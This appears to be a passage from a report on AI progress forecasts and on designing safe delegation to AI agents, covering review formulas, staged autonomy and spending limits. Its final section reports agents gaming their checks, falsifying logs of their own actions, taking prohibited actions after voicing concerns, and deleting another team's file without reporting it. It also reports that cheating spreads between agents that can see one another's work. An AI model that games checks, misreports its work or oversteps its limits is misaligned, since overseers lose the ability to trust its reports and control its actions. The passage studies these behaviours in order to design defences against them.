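Zhao also tested whether steps stay equally hard in a longer job. In each of four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will handle the first 23 minutes of a three-day project as well as a 23-minute task.

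The estimate also assumes that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as those at 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found almost identical doubling times at 50% and 80% success (207 and 204 days), but couldn't reliably measure horizons even at 95%.

Work inside companies is a harder test than METR's tasks. Naam estimated that agents have a 16-minute time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's research tasks. From there, the horizon would have to double about 11 times for an agent to do 27-hour tasks with 99% success. That would take 40 months at METR's pace, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

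However, requiring 99% success is often too strict. Ord reads METR's data as showing that the people it tested succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Some probably lacked context that an employee would have, but few employers could demand 99% success on three-day projects from their staff. A firm that would accept 90% might have to wait 10 to 16 months, or less if it can easily detect failures and have the agent try again.

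### Patel, Erdil and automated AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to make one of the better arguments from disappointing experience with AI at work. In 2025 he argued that models don't learn on the job as people do. A new employee improves over six months by picking up context and correcting mistakes, while a model that retains nothing between sessions stays at its first-day level, however capable it is. This would explain why models that do very well on tests have been hard to use as employees, and it fits the new-hire test well.

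Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), however, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still says that weak learning impairs models' productivity, that they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit Patel's videos. The new forecast relies on AI automating AI research, which could produce models that learn well enough to do ordinary jobs. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and Patel thinks much of AI research is similar because researchers can measure whether a change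 makes a model better.

Failed rollouts at banks and restaurants are therefore very weak evidence against Patel's forecast. AI research takes place at a few companies with the strongest models, and it could speed up while agents elsewhere are still failing. A better objection is that most of the work in AI research is choosing what to measure, and an AI system may learn to game a bad measure. Patel replies in the same discussion that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This reply is more convincing for improving a model's predictions than for teaching it a job, because an employer's standards are harder to put into a test.

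In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an explosion in AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. They mainly disagree about whether AI systems could keep making research much more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Results from customer service rollouts can't settle that question.

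Failed rollouts are more relevant to an older argument for long timelines. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. If automation likewise needs other changes besides very capable AI, many early rollouts should fail because those changes haven't happened yet. The failures are only modest support for this argument, since we would also expect them if models aren't reliable yet.

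### Revenue and research as counter-evidence

AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence against the view that nearly all rollouts fail. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined \$90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had already reached \$100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was about \$65 billion in September. Customers can cancel, so revenue on this scale is hard to explain if most of them get nothing for their money.

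AI revenue doesn't show how much work people have delegated. Firms pay for an assistant even when a clerk checks its every answer, and they pay for an agent's failed attempts. Consumers pay too, and usage targets inflate some of the sales. If a worker costs \$100,000 a year, \$100 billion in annual revenue would pay for a million workers. If AI did the same work at a tenth of the price, it would be doing the work of ten million. If people used it as an assistant worth slightly more than it cost, it might replace hardly anyone. Revenue would be the same in all three cases, so it is better evidence that AI is useful than that firms can use it without supervision.

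Patel reports that Anthropic estimates its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is closer to a measure of delegation than the share of code that AI writes. If a developer spends four hours of a ten-hour task writing code and six deciding what to build and checking it, an AI that writes every line instantly still leaves 60% of the work. "Led" suggests that Claude also makes some of the decisions, although Anthropic defined the term and has an interest in the result.

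METR spent three months studying Anthropic from inside. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports these redactions and says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

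Even with these doubts, Anthropic's experience counts against the first argument, because at least one organisation seems to have handed a substantial share of skilled work to AI within six months. But Anthropic is unusual in having the strongest models, staff who built them, and many results that a computer can check. A retailer can learn from it that large-scale delegation is possible, but can't expect the same timetable.

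### When the least automated task limits output

A company can automate most of a job and still gain little. Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share $a$ of a worker's time, does them instantly and for nothing, and the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. Output per worker then rises by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and economists use similar models for automation.

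| Share of the work AI takes over | Output per worker, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 80% to 90% doubles output, while raising it from zero to 10% barely changes output. Productivity can therefore stay almost flat for years and then rise steeply, even if models improve steadily. This gives some support to people who expect a jump, and it makes small gains today poor evidence that later gains will be small. But the final tasks may also be the hardest to automate, which could delay the steep rise for a long time.

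Checking lowers the gain. If people need a fraction $c$ of the old time to check the automated work, the formula becomes

$$G = \frac{1}{1-a+ac}.$$

If AI does 90% of the work, and checking it takes a fifth of the time people used to spend doing it, output rises to 3.6 times its old level, compared with 10 times if no checks were needed. Even if AI did all the work, output could rise only fivefold until checking became faster. Checking can therefore become the main limit on output just when the models have become very good.

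In the stricter version of the model, workers can't move to the remaining tasks, and the slowest task limits output, as when the supervisor can countersign only 1,000 refunds a day. The shop can loosen that limit by changing the countersigning rule, so the prediction applies only to the current workflow.

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Patel puts information technology at 1% of the economy. If AI did all of that work for nothing and everyone else worked as before, total output would rise by about 1%. Cheap software would presumably help other industries too, so the true gain would be larger. How much larger depends on the work AI still can't do.

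### Capability, adoption, productivity and jobs

A failed rollout is evidence about only part of what people call "AI progress", and forecasters have predicted some parts much better than others. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated what models would be able to do. Todd was more bullish than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

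Forecasts of AI use at work were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. They also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

| Forecast | What it is about | How much failed rollouts add |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What models can do in a good attempt | Very little, because tests measure it sooner and more directly |
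| Adoption | How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work | A lot, if researchers also count successes and second attempts |
| Productivity | How much more firms produce per hour of work | Something, if the firm measured its output before and after |
| Jobs | How many people employers need | Little without knowing about demand |

Failed rollouts help show how reliably models do messy work, a question close to capability. Newsroom America reports that METR's newer tests show models are weaker on tasks that need judgement, which didn't surprise Kapoor. An employer's error logs could show the same weakness on ordinary work, including the missing context and impossible requests that benchmarks leave out. Published logs from ten agents would be more useful for measuring this reliability than a survey of a thousand executives.

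A firm's second attempt to use AI is often more informative about adoption than its first. A firm that drops an agent in 2025 and buys a better one in 2026 has delayed adoption by a year, but a firm whose staff or customers lost trust may wait much longer, even after the models are good enough. Surveys that count only abandoned projects can't distinguish these two cases.

Employment is the outcome least directly tied to how rollouts go. If an agent lets each clerk handle twice as many refunds and the shop still gets 1,000 requests a day, the shop needs half as many clerks. A software company whose developers become twice as productive may keep all of its developers if it can sell twice as much software. Employers also freeze hiring because of gains they expect, so a rollout can reduce the number of jobs even if it later fails.

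## Designing safe delegation to AI agents

A company that tries an AI agent for a second time has to decide which tasks to hand over, what the agent may do alone, and when to take the work back. Delegation is safe if it meets three conditions:

- The agent and the people who review its work together reach a reliability that the company set in advance, at a total cost it can accept.
- When the agent makes a mistake, the harm stays within a known limit.
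- A named person answers for the results and can stop the agent.

Safe delegation requires a reliable agent, a limit on the harm it can do, and a person responsible for it. A company can meet one of these conditions and miss the others. A coding agent that gets 99.9% of its commands right can still delete a live database. A refund agent limited to \$20 per refund can't do much harm on any one request, but it wastes money if half its decisions are wrong. If nobody is responsible for an agent, a fault can last for months while each department assumes another is monitoring it.

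*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a similar standard, "justified delegation". This is the largest class of tasks for which a system can show that it is competent, stay within limited authority, provide evidence of outcomes and side effects, and return to a safe state when its assumptions fail. The paper offers this as a heuristic for deciding when to give a system more authority. Cost needs a separate test, because a system could meet this standard and still cost more than a clerk.

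### Choosing the task

The total cost of using an agent depends partly on the cost of each review, how many errors reviewers catch, and how much damage the missed errors do. A task therefore suits delegation if people can check the work easily, undo mistakes, and tolerate any they can't undo.

When an agent's work is easy to check, reviews cost less and catch more mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues add that when anyone can verify the result, a company doesn't need to trust the agent that produced it.

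Reversibility reduces the cost of a missed error, but only if somebody notices in time. If $v$ is the chance that someone discovers the error while they can still undo it, $u$ is the cost of undoing it, and $L_0$ is the full cost of an error that stands, then the average cost of a missed error is

$$L = v\,u + (1-v)\,L_0.$$

Without review, the refund agent that gets 12% of requests wrong costs the shop \$7.70 a request, compared with \$6 for a clerk. If the shop holds each payment for two days, it can use the warehouse's records, which arrive in that time, to catch 70% of the errors and undo them for \$6 each. The average error then costs \$22.20 instead of \$60, and the total falls to \$3.16 a request. The hold saves money without making the agent more accurate, but customers wait longer for their refunds.

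Some errors do far more harm than others, and the average can hide the worst cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them as doing minor damage or none, but 3.4% as doing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than a misspelled name, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. They suggest that a company should consider how much damage an agent's worst mistake would do, as well as its typical one.

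| Task | Checking the result | Undoing a mistake | Worst likely cost | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages by topic | Takes seconds | Easy | A late reply | Agent acts; staff check a sample |
| Refunds under \$20 | Takes minutes | Possible until the money goes out | \$20 each | Agent acts; staff check doubtful cases and a sample |
| Rewriting code that has good tests | Takes seconds, for what the tests cover | Easy before release | A broken product | Agent works on a copy; a developer approves the release |
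| Advice on a legal dispute | Takes hours | Hard once a client has acted on it | A lost case | Lawyer uses an assistant and remains the author |
| Deleting customer records | Easy beforehand | Impossible without a backup | Loss of the business's records | Agent prepares a list; a person deletes |

A company can often make an agent's actions easier to reverse or check without waiting for a better model. For example, a backup makes deletion reversible, and merging three refund policies into one makes every refund decision easier to check.

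### Deciding what people review

A company with a good routing signal can review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not*, a 2026 paper by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI, presents a method for finding out how much review a particular agent needs. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers.

Their basic formula gives the reliability $R$ of the agent and its reviewers together:

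$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h.$$

Here $c$ is the share of cases that the company accepts without review, $a$ is their success rate, and $a_h$ is the success rate of the cases people review. (In the break-even condition, $a$ stood for the agent's running cost.) If the shop accepts 70% of decisions without review, and 95% of those and 90% of the reviewed decisions are right, overall reliability is 93.5%.

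Chatrath and colleagues applied this to clinical audits. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and it states how confident it is. The hospital accepts answers above a chosen confidence level and sends the rest to a clinician. The researchers ran 16 agents on 750 cases and set a reliability target of 76%. Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

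| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Success rate of accepted cases, from the formula | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

For 1,000 audits at \$20 a review, the hospital would pay \$7,840 to check GPT-5.4's work and \$5,920 to check Sonnet 5's. The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence indicates which answers need review. Accuracy was measured on one half of the cases and the other figures on the second half. If accuracy was the same in both halves, about 54% of the answers that Sonnet 5's threshold sent to clinicians were wrong, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4. If clinicians had picked Sonnet 5's cases at random, they would have had to review about 75% of them to reach the same reliability.

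Both agents scored well above the 76% target because the test has a safety margin. A hospital that tries many confidence levels on the same cases and picks the cheapest one that reaches 76% will often pick one that reached it by chance. So Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's confidence level on 375 cases, requiring 81%, and tested it unchanged on the other 375. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was at least 76%. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the chosen levels passed with this margin and only 46% without it.

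The stricter test changed which agent looked best. GLM-5.2 had the lowest review rate, 10.9%, and reached 76.2% on the second set of cases, but it failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence across its cases. The only setting that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician.

No clinicians took part in the test, so the researchers assumed that reviewed cases would be right 90% of the time. Overall reliability, $R$, is a weighted average of the accuracy of accepted cases, $a$, and reviewed cases, $a_h$, so if accepted cases are right less than 90% of the time, more review can't raise $R$ above 90%. To exceed 90%, a hospital needs better reviewers or an agent whose accepted answers are more reliable than the reviewers'. Even for a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to review.

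The assumption that 90% of reviewed cases come out right may be too high, because reviewers get the cases that are hardest for the agent, and people who approve cases all day tend to stop looking closely. Sonnet 5's setting would still pass if only 68% of reviewed cases came out right, while GPT-5.4's would need 81% and GPT-5.6 Luna's 89%. A hospital can measure its clinicians' actual accuracy by mixing cases with known answers into their queue.

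The clinical audit also covers only one workflow, and it is a fairly lenient test. The agent judges past events and takes no action, and every wrong verdict counts equally, though a missed kidney injury could matter more than a false alarm. A 76% target is also low, since even at the 85.6% that Sonnet 5 reached, about one audit in seven would be wrong.

The gap of ten percentage points between the two agents may not hold at other targets. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the best of all 16 agents at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet 62% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 34% of MiniMax's, because the nearest confidence cutoff that met the target for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing agents across a range of targets.

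A company has to repeat the test when it changes the model, the agent's tools or the kind of cases. One team described in *Measuring Agents in Production* had to keep an old model running because newer ones broke its agent. If only the target or the cost of a review changes, the company can recalculate from its existing results.

### What working agents have in common

Few companies run a test like READY's before they launch an agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes what they do instead, based on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot.

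Of these 86 agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the designers fixed the order of the tasks in advance. For example, an insurance agent always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then looked for risks. Only one agent could explore freely, and it worked in a *sandbox*, a test environment cut off from live systems, where software checked its changes.

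Teams also limited the damage agents could do. One agent that investigated software faults could write reports for engineers but couldn't change anything. Some companies launched agents for their own employees before customers, since colleagues could report wrong answers directly. Most teams relied on people to check the output, though only 31 respondents answered the question about checking. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

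A few teams already reviewed outputs selectively. An AI model scored each output, and experts checked the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, the experts would have missed any errors in outputs the model scored highly.

The study covered mainly agents that had reached production, so it doesn't show that short runs make agents succeed. Suppose 100 teams build short-run agents and 30 reach production, while 20 teams build long-run agents and 14 reach production. Short-run agents would then make up 68% of the agents in production, even though long-run agents succeeded more than twice as often. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how many agents of each kind companies had abandoned.

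In the study, research prototypes ran for more steps than deployed agents, which suggests that teams cut back autonomy before launch. But many prototypes may never have been meant for customers. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' networks, and some of the pilots may have failed since.

Short runs should still help, because errors add up over many steps. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. The right number of steps between checks has probably risen since 2025 because models have improved so much. A company that copies the ten-step limit today may be interrupting its agents more often than it needs to, and it can find out by testing longer runs in a sandbox.

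### Stages, limits and triggers

Research groups that have proposed rules for delegation recommend similar safeguards. According to *AESP* (2026), a paper on a payment protocol for AI agents, the framework by Tomašev and colleagues has nine parts, including tool access, monitoring, permissions and rollback, but doesn't specify how to implement them. *HAIF* adds a register of every task a team has delegated, with the reason, the level of autonomy and the agent's record. These are proposals, and their agreement doesn't show that the safeguards work. The main argument for each safeguard is that it would have prevented a past failure.

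With staged autonomy, an agent earns authority by doing well with less of it. The refund shop might use these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide past requests, with no effect on customers | Errors on fewer than 5% of 500 requests with known answers |
| 2 | Suggest decisions that a clerk approves | The same on 500 new requests; the shop has measured the clerks' time |
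| 3 | Pay refunds up to \$20; clerks check doubtful cases and a random sample | No serious error in 3,000 fully checked decisions |
| 4 | Pay refunds up to \$100, with the same checks | The agent goes back a stage if its record worsens |

Delegating in stages prevents a company from acting before it has results. The Commonwealth Bank acted too early when it announced job cuts within weeks of launching its voice bot. A shop that keeps its clerks until the end of stage 3 has time to find out whether the agent can do their work.

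But guarding against rare errors with stages takes a lot of checking. If 3,000 checked decisions contain no serious error, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At six minutes a check, that takes 300 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 30,000 hours. Few shops can spend that much time, so they need limits that keep the damage from a rare error small.

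An agent needs a limit on the total of its actions as well as on each one. An agent that decides 1,000 requests a day and can pay \$100 on each could lose \$100,000 before anyone looks at the day's total. If the payment system also stops at \$30,000 a day, the shop can lose no more than that each day. Limits on quantities, which Taco Bell's ordering system lacked, and limits on data also restrict the harm an agent can do. An agent that can open only the record of the customer it is dealing with can't reveal anyone else's address.

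When an action is hard to undo, an organization can often add a reversible step before it. The agent can work on a copy, which was Replit's remedy. Or it can mark a record for deletion, and the system can delete the record 30 days later unless somebody objects.

Logs let a company trace the cause when an agent fails. Some companies in Sinch's survey withdrew an agent because they couldn't find out what had gone wrong. A useful log records the customer's message, the version of the policy in force, every tool the agent used and every result the tools returned.

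The shop should also decide in advance when to withdraw the agent, because a manager who has already announced a success may keep finding reasons to wait. Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of 4%, fully checks 50 random decisions a day, and pauses the agent if six or more are wrong. At a true rate of 4%, this would cause a false alarm about once every 70 days. If a change to the model pushed the rate to 16%, the shop would have an 83% chance of noticing on the first day and a 97% chance by the second. Some errors, such as sending an address to a stranger, should stop the agent the first time they happen. *HAIF* recommends making it routine to hand work back to people without blame, because organisations under pressure tend to keep increasing what they delegate.

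All this depends on reviewers having enough time. If clerks review 300 of the day's 1,000 decisions at five minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours a day and require between three and four full-time people. *HAIF* treats review as planned work and tells teams to record how long it takes and how often reviewers accept a wrong answer.

Reviewers also need the authority to pause the agent. A clerk who notices it refunding the wrong orders, for example, should be able to stop it without waiting for a manager. The person named as responsible for the agent should have the same power, and should see the cost of its errors as well as the savings. Courts and tribunals may hold the company liable whoever that person is, but naming someone gives at least one employee a reason to check the agent's work.

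### When an agent games its checks

These safeguards are mostly designed for honest mistakes, which review and sampling can find. But an agent can also engage in *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Suppose the shop counts a request as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within 48 hours. An agent that makes random errors will sometimes refund the wrong order, the customer will write back, and the shop will see the problem. An agent that games the check could tell every difficult customer to wait three days for an answer. The shop would count all of those requests as resolved, so its resolution rate would rise even though its service had got worse.

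This undermines the READY formula, which depends on how accurately the company measures success. The shop that accepts 70% of decisions and finds 95% of those right calculates a reliability of 93.5%. If the agent had gamed the check on ten of every 100 accepted decisions, only 85% would actually be right, and reliability would be 86.5%. Asking for higher confidence might not help, because a confidence threshold removes cases in which the agent signals doubt, and an agent can be very confident that a gamed answer will pass.

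Changing the check while keeping the task the same can help tell gaming from random error. If the shop starts counting replies within five days instead of two, random errors should stay about as common. If the agent then starts telling customers to wait six days, it is responding to the check.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Rates differ widely between models. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

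The scenarios presumably contain more chances to cheat than a day of refund requests, so a shop shouldn't expect exactly these rates. The ranking near the top is uncertain too, because Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Still, the differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be noise.

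A buyer couldn't have predicted these differences from accuracy. Claude Opus 5 tied for the highest accuracy in the clinical audits and needed less review than most agents there, but according to Faisal it cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The two results don't conflict because the tasks were different, and a company needs both measurements.

Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models' hacking skills and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five cheated without being prompted to, and when asked about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some of this was clearly not a misunderstanding, since The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6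 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Hacking tests may produce more cheating than office work does because they reward unusual shortcuts. But AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss cases.

Logs can be unreliable too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had tried to mislead their automated scorer, and that some of the agents' records of their own actions were partly false. A shop should therefore keep its logs in a system that the agent can't write to, and compare them with outside records, such as the bank's list of payments.

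Using a second agent as a check also has limits, because cheating can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that worked on tasks and could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to see. On these, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

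A company can gain a lot of accuracy by taking the majority answer from five agents whose errors are independent. But if the agents can read one another's work, the other four may copy one agent's cheat and all vote for the same gamed answer. The company should therefore prevent the agents from seeing one another's work, and when it rejects a gamed answer, it should also remove that answer from any record that other agents can read.

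The best way to find gaming is to redo a random sample of the work from the original evidence. A clerk would read the customer's message and the order record, decide the request, and only then look at what the agent did. If the agent games 2% of decisions, a sample of 100 a week has an 87% chance of including at least one gamed decision. If it games 0.8%, the chance is 55% in the first week and 96% within four weeks. Efroni warns that both human inspection and AI judges can miss reward hacking, and so designs test tasks with detectable opportunities to cheat. The shop could do the same before launch, for example by letting the agent close some test requests without deciding them and counting how often it does.

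A shop that accepts random errors in 2% of cases shouldn't accept gaming at the same rate. Random errors are likely to stay near 2% while the work stays the same, but gaming can become much more common once the agent faces a weaker check. When the shop finds gaming, it should move the agent back a stage and repair the check before restoring any authority. The \$30,000 daily limit protects the shop whether the agent is mistaken or gaming, provided the agent can't change it.
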